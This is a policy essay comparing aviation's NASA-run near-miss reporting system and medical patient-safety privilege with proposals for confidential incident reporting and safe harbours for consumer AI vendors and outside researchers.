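The US requires aviation accidents to be reported, but it collects most near-misses through a voluntary scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all submit reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, funds the scheme, and NASA runs it. American hospitals also have a voluntary scheme, which offers stronger protection against lawsuits, but outsiders learn less from it. Consumer AI could borrow from both, although chatbot and toy vendors lack some of the conditions that help ASRS work.

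The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of a crash that followed a near-miss at another airline. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

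The FAA launched a reporting programme in spring 1975. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that pilots would hesitate to confess to the agency that could punish them, so it asked NASA to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

### One report through ASRS

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once flew through a corner of the controlled airspace around a major airport without permission. He thought he had been cleared to enter because another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's message. No harm resulted, but the same confusion could have caused a collision on a busier day. In *Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID essay about a proposed reporting exchange for AI, he writes that he reported the incident to ASRS because NASA had no interest in blaming him.

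A pilot in his position today would probably file online, which takes about half an hour. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are retired controllers, mechanics, and active or retired pilots, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time. They look for urgent dangers and combine reports of the same event into one record.

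An analyst may phone the pilot to clear up a detail, using the name and contact details on a strip at the top of the form. NASA later returns the strip without keeping a copy, removes other identifying details and destroys the original report. ASRS is therefore confidential while the analysts are working and effectively anonymous afterwards. This allows follow-up calls, which a fully anonymous form would not, without leaving a permanent file of names that lawyers could demand.

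The returned strip also proves that the pilot filed a report. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, such as a controller, it may still record it. But under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
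- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The first condition is stricter than it sounds. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears pilots' appeals and also investigates accidents, agreed that a pilot's conduct had been neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the pilot could not use the waiver.

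The FAA also promises not to ask NASA for reports or use them to punish anyone, except when the reports concern accidents or crimes. NASA passes accident reports to the Safety Board and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the reporter's name included. The FAA wrote in 2021 that NASA had never breached the confidentiality of the other reports.

If a report describes a danger that somebody could remove, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever is responsible, but it cannot order a repair. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might miss in bad weather. After another, an FAA office found that two of its charts showed different directions for a holding pattern and arranged a correction.

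Other reports appear in a free monthly newsletter. NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026) includes one from a private pilot who lifted off just in time to clear a pickup truck whose driver had gone onto the runway to look for a hubcap. NASA does not verify these stories, but readers can learn from them that a quiet runway may not be empty. Researchers can also search and download the reporters' own accounts through NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, although it contains fewer than 20% of reports, according to FAA's *Business Rules*.

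### Volume, cost and the railway copy

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Reports since 1976 | Over 2.3 million |
| Reports in 2023 | 106,087 |
| Monthly average in 2025 | About 11,000 |
| Reports in April 2026 | 9,881 |
| Alerts in April 2026 | 52 |
| Alerts since 1976 | Over 8,150 |

NASA has issued about one alert for every 280 reports. This yield is low, but each report costs little to process. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, puts the contract cost at about $3 million a year and the likely volume at up to 126,000 reports, or about $24 per report.

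Airlines forward about 85% of those reports from their own internal systems, so most reporters' employers already know what happened, and NASA mainly adds protection from the regulator and a wider audience. Reporting directly to NASA matters more to people without an airline's reporting system. One commenter on the filing wrote that ASRS fills gaps for private operators, individual pilots and smaller companies, who are aviation's closest equivalent to a small AI vendor.

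A reporting system can struggle even when a neutral body receives the reports. NASA also runs a confidential system for American railways, modelled on ASRS, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railroads took part and that some left because they thought it ineffective. NASA expected about 4,000 railway reports a year for roughly the same contract cost as ASRS, or $750 per report. The FAA involved the aviation industry early in the design of ASRS, which Wei and Heim count among the reasons for its success. A new scheme for AI could easily start out more like the railway system than like ASRS.

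### Legal privilege in medicine

A nurse who nearly gives a patient the wrong drug may fear her manager's reaction, while her hospital fears a lawsuit if the same mistake later hurts someone. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 mainly addresses the fear of lawsuits. It lets hospitals and other providers send reports of errors and near-misses to patient safety organisations, which analyse them and advise on prevention. Material prepared for this purpose is privileged, so a patient's lawyer generally cannot obtain it or use it in court. The privilege does not cover ordinary medical records, which patients can still use in lawsuits.

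| | ASRS | Patient safety organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals, often through an airline | Mostly hospitals and other providers |
| Who receives the reports | NASA | Many separate organisations |
| Main legal protection | The FAA waives some penalties | Courts generally cannot order disclosure |
| Who can read the lessons | Anyone | Mainly the providers that take part |

An FAA waiver does not protect a pilot or airline from an injured passenger's claim, so the medical privilege is closer to what AI companies that fear lawsuits seem to want. But Florida's supreme court limited that privilege in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), ruling that the Act did not override patients' right under the state constitution to see records of adverse incidents. An AI privilege would raise the same conflict, since the parents of a child injured by a toy would have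 a strong claim to know what the maker had known.

Legal protection has not led hospital staff to report most harm. In a study published in 2012, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services had doctors search the records of Medicare patients for harm, then checked how many of the events were in the hospitals' incident reporting systems. About 14% were. The most common explanation was that staff had not thought they needed to report the event. The same office reported in 2025 that hospitals had failed to capture about half of harm events, though the two figures may not be directly comparable.

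Both studies examined actual harm, which usually leaves a trace in a patient's record. Staff may well report an even smaller share of near-misses, because a nurse who picks up the wrong vial and puts it back unused has nothing to explain.

Aviation reporting can be much more complete for some kinds of event. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems received reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. But a bird strike is hard to overlook and rarely the pilot's fault. A chatbot's bad answer is probably more like a misread dose, which is easy to miss and embarrassing to admit. Anonymity would not entirely remove the embarrassment, since Wei and Heim also cite research in which people using anonymous systems still feared being identified.

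In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI in healthcare. It recommends voluntary, "blinded" reporting of AI-related safety events, which means removing identifying details before sharing an account. Hospitals can report through existing channels such as patient safety organisations.

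If a transcription tool wrongly added drug use to a patient's record and a doctor corrected the error before anyone acted on it, the hospital could report a near-miss in this way. A patient who asked a chatbot for medical advice at home would have no such channel, because the guidance is for healthcare organisations.

### Fixes and prevented accidents

The painted X and the corrected chart are documented results of ASRS alerts. NASA also says the system contributed considerably to a 1981 rule that bars crews from non-essential activities during critical phases of flight. It is much harder to show that any of these changes prevented a crash, and NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". US airlines became very safe while ASRS was running, but aircraft, training and weather forecasts also improved over those decades.

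Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, used data from 1990 to 2007 to examine whether US airlines became safer after different kinds of event. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near-misses that had looked harmless. Even so, Madsen thought that airlines paid more attention to near-misses than any other industry did, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016).

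These results suggest that airlines can learn from near-misses, but they don't isolate the effect of ASRS. They also can't rule out the effects of other changes that followed an alarming event, such as closer attention from the regulator.

Wei and Heim cite stronger evidence that a different kind of reporting reduces harm. After US states required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general, consumers' identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average. However, those reports were mandatory and concerned breaches that had already happened. Companies may have improved their security because they feared exposure, without learning anything from one another's reports.

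Records are also useless if nobody acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The Safety Board later counted more than 15,000 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when helicopters and airliners came close to each other there. ThinkReliability's *Near Misses are Crystal Balls* describes this as years of warnings and wasted opportunities. The company sells incident-analysis services, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion seems right.

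### Why the reports cannot give rates

The number of voluntary reports depends on how many events occur and what share of them people report. Suppose 1,000 similar events happen in one year and pilots report 10% of them, giving 100 reports. The next year there are 800 events, but pilots report 20%, giving 160 reports. Reports have risen by 60% even though events have fallen by 20%.

Shostack's *Airline Close Calls* quotes a New York Times finding that near-misses of one kind in the ASRS database had more than doubled in a decade. The newspaper could not tell whether flying had become more dangerous or people were reporting more. NASA called the high number of ASRS reports in 2023 a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*.

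Falling numbers are also hard to interpret. When reports to another voluntary aviation programme declined in 2025, its operator suggested that the cause could be better safety or lower participation. AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025) suggests that lower participation may be the more likely cause, because reporting to ASRS had not slowed.

Reporters also make mistakes. Flight recorders show that even senior pilots often misjudge how far an aircraft drops in turbulence. The FAA therefore advises against using ASRS to study trends or compare how often different events occur, but considers it very effective for identifying hazards.

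Surveying a sample of people does not rely on volunteers, so it should solve part of the problem. NASA tried this with a large survey of pilots, but a committee of the National Academies found many implausible answers. Some pilots claimed to have flown 300 to 650 flights in 60 days, which at the high end is almost 11 a day. Wood (2009), in *Safety survey yields unreliable data*, reported the committee's conclusion that nobody should use the survey to measure rates or trends.

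Consumer AI has an advantage here because a random sample of stored conversations does not depend on anyone's memory or willingness to report. Estimates from such a sample would track trends better than a count of complaints, but complaints would be more useful for finding failures the company had not thought to look for.

### Is there a fixed ratio?

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, proposed that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers have drawn this ratio as a triangle ever since, and many have inferred that preventing events at the base will reduce serious accidents at the top in proportion.

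The proportions vary with the type of event. Major harm is rare among reported hospital events but common when aircraft collide in the air. Informa Markets counted 23 midair collisions in the United States between May 2015 and April 2018, of which ten were fatal and only seven caused no injuries.

Near-misses and accidents also don't always happen in the same places. A study of close encounters in 50 busy urban areas found some alarming ones, but none of the 23 collisions in the same period happened in those areas. Most were in rural or suburban areas, and nine were in or near the circuits that aircraft fly around an airport before landing. Controllers and warning devices may prevent close encounters from becoming collisions in busy airspace, while pilots at small airfields rely more on their own eyes. A regulator that focused only on the places with the most near-misses would have overlooked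 these accidents.

Chatbot vendors could make the same mistake. Suppose a chatbot gives 3,000 users absurd recipes and ten users dangerous advice about suicide. Fixing the recipes would remove more than 99% of the recorded near-misses but might not prevent any deaths. Near-misses are a useful guide to accidents only when the two share a cause, so a vendor should judge its progress on each kind of failure separately.

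### When a near-miss makes people feel safer

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near-miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a mission's success, a near-miss or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both quite differently from the one whose mission failed. They apparently judged the manager by the outcome and overlooked the role of luck.

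In a second set of experiments, participants decided how to operate a simulated Mars rover whose wheels might fail. Everyone saw the same data on past failures, but only some read an extra paragraph about earlier near-misses (Dillon and Tinsley, supplementary material). Those who read it were more likely to choose the riskier option. Student participants could earn money based on their results, so they had some reason to take the choice seriously.

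Becoming a little more confident after a lucky escape can be rational. Suppose an operator thinks the chance that a drive destroys the rover's wheels is equally likely to be 40% or 10%, and so estimates the risk at 25%. After one safe drive, the 10% figure becomes somewhat more plausible, and by Bayes' rule the estimate falls to 22%. The researchers considered this explanation but concluded that participants felt safer without necessarily having lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, which is a worse reason to take a risk.

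How people interpret a near-miss can reverse its effect. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios about hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling. People took more risks after a near-miss they saw as a disaster that did not happen, but were more willing to take precautions after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened. On PreventionWeb, the researchers call the first kind "resilient", meaning it makes the system look strong, and the second "vulnerable", meaning it makes the system look weak. The choices were hypothetical, but the airlines' failure to improve after harmless-looking events fits this pattern.

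Design World describes a study of anomalies on uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. The study found that NASA was more likely to recognise near-misses, and less likely to treat them as successes, when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of a project.

A report's wording could therefore affect what readers do about the incident. "Nobody drank the mixture" makes Pak'nSave's recipe bot sound safe enough. "The bot recommended a toxic drink, and nothing in the product stopped it from reaching a shopper" describes the same event but gives an engineer a reason to fix the product. A good form would have people describe what would have happened if the last safeguard had failed.

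### What carries over to consumer AI

Vendors, like pilots, need someone to report to who cannot punish them. For FoloToy, reporting to an independent body would have been safer than reporting to OpenAI, and that body could have told other toy makers. Instead, the details of the talking bear's repair stayed within FoloToy, much as United's warning stayed within United.

Open lessons would work for AI too if they included enough technical detail. Until 1995, the ASRS data that the FAA publishes left out the make and model of the aircraft. The equivalent for a chatbot is the name and version of the underlying model. Naming the model would rarely identify the vendor, since many vendors use the same few models, but an unusual product would be harder to disguise.

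Consumer AI products share only some of their technology. Competing airlines use the same runways and charts, so one correction helps them all. AI vendors often use the same model, and its developer could improve many products at once by retraining it. But each vendor adds its own instructions and filters, and the developer may replace the model before anyone reads a near-miss report. Wei and Heim add that harms from general-purpose AI span many industries and that competition already discourages developers from sharing technical information.

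Consumer generative AI has no licensed professionals to report near-misses. Pilots are trained to recognise a dangerous event, and they have a reason to spend half an hour reporting it because the FAA's waiver can protect their licence. A parent who hears a toy say something alarming has neither the training nor a licence to protect. An engineer at the toy company may recognise the problem, but also has no licence to protect and could lose their job for reporting it. If the company files the report instead, its managers and lawyers will decide what to include. ASRS offers little guidance on company reports, because NASA takes reports from individuals rather than businesses.

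Aviation also has independent ways to detect events. A controller could have seen Accascina's aircraft on radar whether or not he reported the mistake. Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's essay, pointed out that an AI oversight body has no equivalent and depends on what companies choose to disclose. A waiver is therefore worth much less to an AI company. If a pilot faces a $10,000 penalty and a 50% chance of discovery, immunity is worth $5,000 on average. For a vendor with the same penalty and a 1% chance of discovery, it is worth $100. Outside testers raise that chance for the products they choose, but they cannot monitor private conversations.

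A regulator can waive only the penalties it can impose. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States would not have penalised Pak'nSave or FoloToy for their near-misses, so immunity from those laws would not have benefited either company. Governments could create a duty and waive the penalty for companies that report promptly, but Flores doubts that legislators would offer AI providers this after the containment failures of 2026. For a small vendor that mostly fears lawsuits, a limited privilege like the one in medicine would probably be a stronger incentive, as long as injured users could still obtain the original conversations.

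## Proposals for confidential reporting of near-misses

Pilots report near-misses partly because the reports go to NASA, which cannot punish them. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have proposed several ways to give AI companies a similar assurance. They agree that somebody outside the company should receive the reports, but disagree about whether companies should have to report and what protection they should get in return. None of the main proposals was written with talking toys or recipe planners in mind, and one would exclude small vendors.

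### Four designs

In 2023, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties proposed the reporting system closest to aviation's. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. Shrishak argued that existing catalogues do not prevent incidents because they rely on media reports. He wanted developers, designers and deployers, which would include vendors such as FoloToy, to have incentives to share near-misses, including how they had stopped a serious incident.

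In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) propose combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting because each misses something on its own. They found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had produced few reports, while mandatory reporting misses whatever falls outside the law's scope. Reports from the public are invaluable but also leave gaps. Under their plan, companies would have to report certain incidents and could volunteer others, and the public would have its own form. A separate agency would investigate significant incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. They also suggest exploring an AI equivalent of the flight recorder, which would save a snapshot of the system when something went wrong.

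Dixon and Frase's 2025 follow-up, *Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime*, proposes mandatory reporting for near-misses and voluntary reporting for hazards. Its example of a near-miss is a driverless car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction. Its list of what a report should contain includes the technical causes, the number of people exposed, the existing safeguards and the company's response. That list suits near-misses better than the OECD's 2025 form, which has no question about safeguards.

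*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposed a voluntary national reporting hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, which Robusto wrote for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made much the same case. The hub would accept reports of hazards as well as incidents, and reporters could reveal their identity to its staff alone. Companies that let other contributors see a redacted version of their report could get earlier or fuller access to everyone else's. A company that shared nothing would therefore learn less, which is a sensible way to encourage sharing when most of a report's benefit goes to competitors.

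The newest proposal is a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI. Kara proposes amending existing state and EU laws to require frontier developers to report near-misses, preserve specified data, and plan repairs, which would then be checked. Independent investigators would examine the more serious cases. To encourage early and candid reports, he recommends introducing safe harbours on a trial basis. A trial makes sense because nobody knows how much a given amount of immunity would increase candour.

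Wei and Heim describe any reporting system by seven choices, which make the designs easier to compare:

| Dimension | Shrishak | Dixon and Frase | Federal hub | GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Learning and accountability | Mainly learning | Learning and accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Developers, designers and deployers, to a body on the aviation model | Companies and the public, to an independent body | Companies, staff, researchers and the public, to NIST | Frontier developers, to the authorities that existing laws name |
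| Type of incident | Safety and rights | Safety and rights | Safety, security and rights | Safety and security |
| Level of risk | Near-misses | Harm and near-misses by law, hazards by choice | Harm and hazards | Harm and near-misses |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Mandatory, with voluntary and public channels | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Anonymity | Confidential | The form records who is reporting | Confidential if the reporter wishes | Mostly confidential under existing laws |
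| After the report | Sharing of lessons | Research, and investigation of significant cases | Analysis, partial sharing, possible referral | Investigation, checked repairs, shared lessons |

### Learning and accountability

The first row of the table affects most of the others. To learn from near-misses, an office needs people to describe their own mistakes in detail, which they do more readily if the reader cannot fine them and will not reveal their names. Accountability, however, requires a regulator that knows who did what and can act on it. If one office tries to do both, a company that expects a fine will send a guarded report or none at all.

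Wei and Heim studied nine industries, including nuclear power, pesticides and dams, and concluded that systems with both goals are rare. They chose their cases deliberately, so this is an informed judgement rather than a measured frequency. They recommend separate systems, and in the longer version of the paper they suggest pairing a learning system like Shrishak's with a public channel whose reports could lead to regulatory audits. US aviation already divides reporting further, with at least eight voluntary programmes for pilots, mechanics and other groups.

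As separate reporting systems multiply, their data can become hard to combine. Wei and Heim count at least 45 requirements for reporting cyber incidents, some of them duplicates, across 22 US federal agencies. Dixon and Frase describe a similar problem in healthcare, where states adopted the same list of serious events in different ways, which made national totals very hard to compile.

European aviation law offers a partial solution. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reports for AI agents, Regulation 376/2014 combines mandatory and voluntary schemes with non-punitive treatment, and requires identities to be removed. People can therefore be required to report without being punished for what they report. This doesn't contradict Wei and Heim, since the regulation still has two schemes, but it suggests that GovAI's combination of a duty to report and a safe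 harbour could work.

### One painkiller report in two systems

Suppose a company with ten employees sells a chatbot that helps people look after elderly parents. A woman mentions that her father takes a cold remedy containing paracetamol. Forty messages later, she asks whether he can also take ordinary paracetamol tablets for his back, and the chatbot says he can take the full dose. Together, the products would give him eight grams of paracetamol a day, twice the usual adult maximum. A pharmacist notices the error when the woman buys the tablets, and the woman complains to the company.

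An engineer finds that the app, which replaces old messages with a summary to save money, had left the cold remedy out of the summary. The engineer makes the app keep a separate list of medicines. Any product that summarises long conversations could omit an allergy or a child's age in the same way, so other vendors would benefit from hearing about the fault.

With the federal hub, the company could choose not to report, since early access to other companies' reports is little use to a vendor that has nobody to read them. If the engineer persuades the owner to report, the owner might write only "wrong dosage advice, now fixed", because the form requires very little. Hub staff would know whom to phone for the missing explanation. But Croxton and colleagues describe follow-up for "credible threat reports", and their examples include biological weapons and market crashes, so a report about a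 painkiller might wait a long time. Even if the staff learn about the summary, the company can stop other contributors from seeing that information by giving up its own early access.

The company would find Dixon and Frase's hybrid reporting system harder to ignore. It would have to report if legislators included small vendors, a question the 2024 paper left for later work. The woman or the pharmacist could also report on a shorter public form, which might reveal that the company had not reported the incident. The company's own form would include questions about technical causes and safeguards, which are the most likely to reveal the faulty summary.

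However, Dixon and Frase's recommendations do not include immunity, so a lawyer might advise the owner to write only "software error". The investigation agency they propose would examine significant incidents, and an overdose that a pharmacist prevented probably wouldn't qualify. The report would then add one to a national count of near-misses involving physical harm, and no other vendor would hear about the summary.

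Invented percentages show how these losses accumulate:

| Step | Federal hub | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| The company reports | 10% | 60% |
| The report explains the cause | 50% | 30% |
| Staff turn it into a lesson | 50% | 20% |
| Other vendors can read the lesson | 60% | 60% |
| Lessons per 1,000 near-misses | 15 | About 22 |

On these numbers, the legal duty brings in six times as many reports but less than one and a half times as many lessons. If the hybrid matched the hub's figures for the second and third steps, it would produce 90 lessons. That would require legal protection and enough analysts to read 600 reports instead of 100.

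Under GovAI's design, the company could not file a report because it does not train frontier models. The developer of the underlying model could report the case only if it spotted the bad answer in its own traffic, and even then it would not learn about the pharmacist.

### Who should receive the reports

Fear of punishment is one reason for companies not to report to regulators. Wei and Heim give another, that a regulator may not want reports that make its own work look poor. It is still useful for the public to report to regulators, since they can order a repair, and Wei and Heim cite evidence that such reports have improved product safety.

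NIST would be a fairly good recipient for companies' own reports. It sets standards, does not punish companies, and already runs a database of software vulnerabilities. But Croxton and colleagues would allow the hub to share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking unspecified steps to limit retribution. A cautious owner would not report under those terms. NASA's rule is narrower. It passes on only accidents and crimes, which gives pilots a much clearer idea of which reports will be shared.

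Investigators may also need to be independent. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, draws on work by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to argue for keeping operators, regulators and investigators separate. Otherwise, operators tend to suppress incident reports, or regulators tend to politicise them. If a country or budget is too small to support three bodies, it seems more important to separate the people who read reports from those who can issue fines than from those who investigate.

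### What a safe harbour would cover

A safe harbour usually covers only some of the penalties and losses that an admission can bring. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the White House's AI task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Such a limit would not block a private lawsuit or stop OpenAI from cutting off a toy maker's access to its models. Confidentiality could prevent the loss of access, as long as OpenAI never learns who reported.

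*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, recommends protection from legal liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". Legislators could write this protection narrowly, so that nobody could use the report against the company but a regulator or an injured user could still act on other evidence. They could also write it broadly, so that the company would escape liability for the event itself. The narrow rule is easier to defend, because it leaves an injured person no worse off than if the company had not reported.

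Companies that fear lawsuits have the most reason to care whether courts could obtain their reports. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over evidence. The survey recorded only what doctors said they would do, and American hospitals still miss a great deal of harm despite having legal privilege. But courts would not necessarily see more if reports were unprotected. Wei and Heim note that companies that fear litigation may deliberately keep fewer records, and that manufacturers have used confidential settlements to keep defects out of public view.

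A workable privilege would protect only what the company wrote for the reporting body. If the painkiller fault later injured somebody, the family's lawyer could still obtain the conversations, the woman's complaint and the dated change to the software. An expert could probably reconstruct the fault from these, but the family would have to pay for that work even though the company had already explained the fault clearly in its protected report. Legislators should acknowledge that cost when they offer the privilege.

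### Hiding the identity of an unusual product

Thousands of airline pilots fly the same aircraft, so naming the aircraft in a report doesn't identify the pilot. But a vendor may sell the only talking bear of its kind, so describing the product could identify the vendor. *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes the resulting trade-off. Categories have to be detailed enough to distinguish one failure from another, but rare combinations of details can identify the reporter. Suppressing rare combinations or adding random noise to the counts protects the reporter, but may erase the unusual failures that readers most need to know about.

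The risk that a report will identify a vendor rises quickly with each added detail. If 2,000 vendors were spread at random across the 800 possible combinations of 20 product types, ten models and four age groups, about 8% of them would have a combination to themselves. Also reporting which of five regions applies would raise that share to about 61%.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests different levels of detail for public release, for reproducing the failure and for court cases. In many cases the public version could describe the mechanism and leave out the product. Engineers could learn what to test from "A chatbot that summarised long conversations forgot a medicine", which doesn't mention elderly parents. Leaving out the product's name would not hide its identity if the fault were in a feature that only one toy has. The reporting body could then ask the vendor's permission to publish,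 or warn similar companies privately. Financial regulators already do something similar, according to *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025), by sending senior risk officers confidential and often redacted advisories about incidents.

Removing the company's name also does little to protect the engineer who reports a near-miss. In a company of ten, perhaps two people understand the summary code, and the owner would know at once which of them had made the report. Croxton and colleagues therefore want both confidentiality and protection against retaliation. Even with a right to sue, an employee may be reluctant to use it against the only employer in town that builds chatbots.

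### Negligent vendors and free riders

A careless vendor could report a fault, claim immunity and leave the product unchanged. ASRS partly addresses this by protecting only inadvertent violations that pilots report promptly. For AI products, the most useful extra condition would be that the vendor fix the fault. GovAI already recommends that developers make plans to fix failures and that somebody check the results. If the painkiller company reported in March, did nothing, and gave another user the same advice in June, it would lose protection for the second event.

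Vendors might also file many vague reports so that nearly any future failure would look like one they had disclosed. Protection should therefore cover only the fault a report describes, which would give vendors a reason to describe it fully.

Companies exploit badly drafted exceptions. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies did not report these breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim cite a study in which consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. They also describe carmakers that denied to investigators that their cars had safety defects, including one that later recalled cars for the same faults. An exemption for "minor" bad answers would similarly invite AI companies to argue that serious ones were minor.

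IAPS suggests a different kind of discipline, a deposit that developers get back in stages if they take part in good faith. This might work for a large developer, but it would be much harder on a ten-person company, so a regulator would have to scale the deposit to revenue or exempt the smallest firms. Someone would also have to judge good faith, which is difficult when the main sign of bad faith is failing to report an incident.

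### Who pays

Croxton and colleagues estimated that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. They based the range loosely on the budgets of two other federal programmes, one of which had $73.9 million in 2024, so the estimate is little more than an informed guess. ASRS costs about $24 per report. To match that on $10 million, the hub would need more than 400,000 reports a year. It would presumably receive far fewer at first, and each might take longer to analyse because chatbots differ in how they are built.

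Congress would have to fund the hub. A levy on large developers would be less exposed to annual budget fights and would charge the companies whose models underlie most of the products. However, it would also give those companies a claim to influence the system. Reporting should be free for vendors, since they already have little reason to report.

### Protection for outside researchers

Outsiders found the faults in the Pak'nSave meal-bot and the Kumma bear. People who test other companies' products need different protection than vendors do. They are not liable for the faults, but a company may close their accounts or threaten to sue them for breaking its terms of service.

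In July 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. According to the Federation of American Scientists, few had kept the promise almost a year later, and the companies' terms of service still prohibited much safety research. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbour. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* summarises a study of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection.

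*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and shared infrastructure for sending each report to every company it might concern. The shared infrastructure would be especially useful for consumer products, because a tester who gets a bad answer from a toy usually cannot tell whether the toy maker or the model's developer should fix it, and other toys may have the same flaw.

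Part of what these proposals call for now exists. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for people who test AI systems in good faith (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reported that it extends to research on unintended behaviour and outputs, and that it builds on a Justice Department decision four years earlier not to prosecute good-faith security research. The main limit is that the safe harbour covers only legal action by the organisation that adopts it, as HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* explains. If a toy maker adopts the standard and the developer of its model does not, a tester is protected only from legal action by the toy maker.

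A researcher's report also describes a flaw that may not be a near-miss, since ordinary users may never have encountered it. Wei and Heim think that flaws only experts can find may need their own channel. The two kinds of report would still work well together, because the body could respond to a researcher's report by asking the vendor to search its logs for the same failure and report how many users had already received the faulty answer.

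### What the critics get right

Confidential reporting can keep people from learning about dangers that threaten them. New York opened a portal for its new AI safety law in November 2026, and the incident reports that developers must file under the law are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The reports cover actual deaths and injuries as well as dangerous behaviour, so a family whose relative was killed could be unable to get the report from the state.

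Defenders of confidential reporting can reply that a near-miss has no injured victim, and that reports of real harm belong in a separate, less confidential system. This reply holds as long as people can tell near-misses from real harm. The April 2025 ChatGPT update showed that a company may not know whether it has hurt anyone. The caring chatbot might likewise have given bad dosage advice to 50 other people, some of whom had no pharmacist catch the error.

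Cancelling the protection whenever an injury came to light would make the original promise worthless. A better rule would keep the report protected but require the vendor to preserve the relevant conversations and warn the users who had received the same advice. Victims would then learn about the danger directly, which a confidential file or an anonymous newsletter could not guarantee. None of the four designs makes such a warning a central condition of protection, which seems to be their most serious omission.

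Wei and Heim are also concerned about regulatory capture. US aviation's voluntary schemes depend on a close relationship between the regulator and the industry, and labour unions help run some of them. AI companies have almost no unions, so a similarly close relationship in AI would mostly be between officials and managers. A public channel that companies do not control would help, and Matias and Zhang also call for independent incident reporting.

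The doubt that legislators would grant AI companies immunity after the break-ins of 2026 is much more plausible for lawsuits, because Congress or the states would have to change the law and explain the change to injured families. It seems too pessimistic about penalties for large developers, given the task force's advice to agencies. Small vendors face few penalties that anyone could waive, so sending reports to a recipient that keeps names secret may help them more than formal immunity. A government could provide such a recipient without taking away any victim's right to sue.

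### Bills and pilots by December 2026

Congress has considered several bills that contain parts of these designs:

| Bill | Main reporting provision | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Act, 2024 | A public database of AI safety and security incidents | Introduced in both chambers, not enacted |
| AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, 2024 | A report on establishing an incident database | Passed a House committee, not enacted |
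| AI Incident Reporting Act, 2026 | Reports to the Commerce Department within seven days | Introduced in the House in June |
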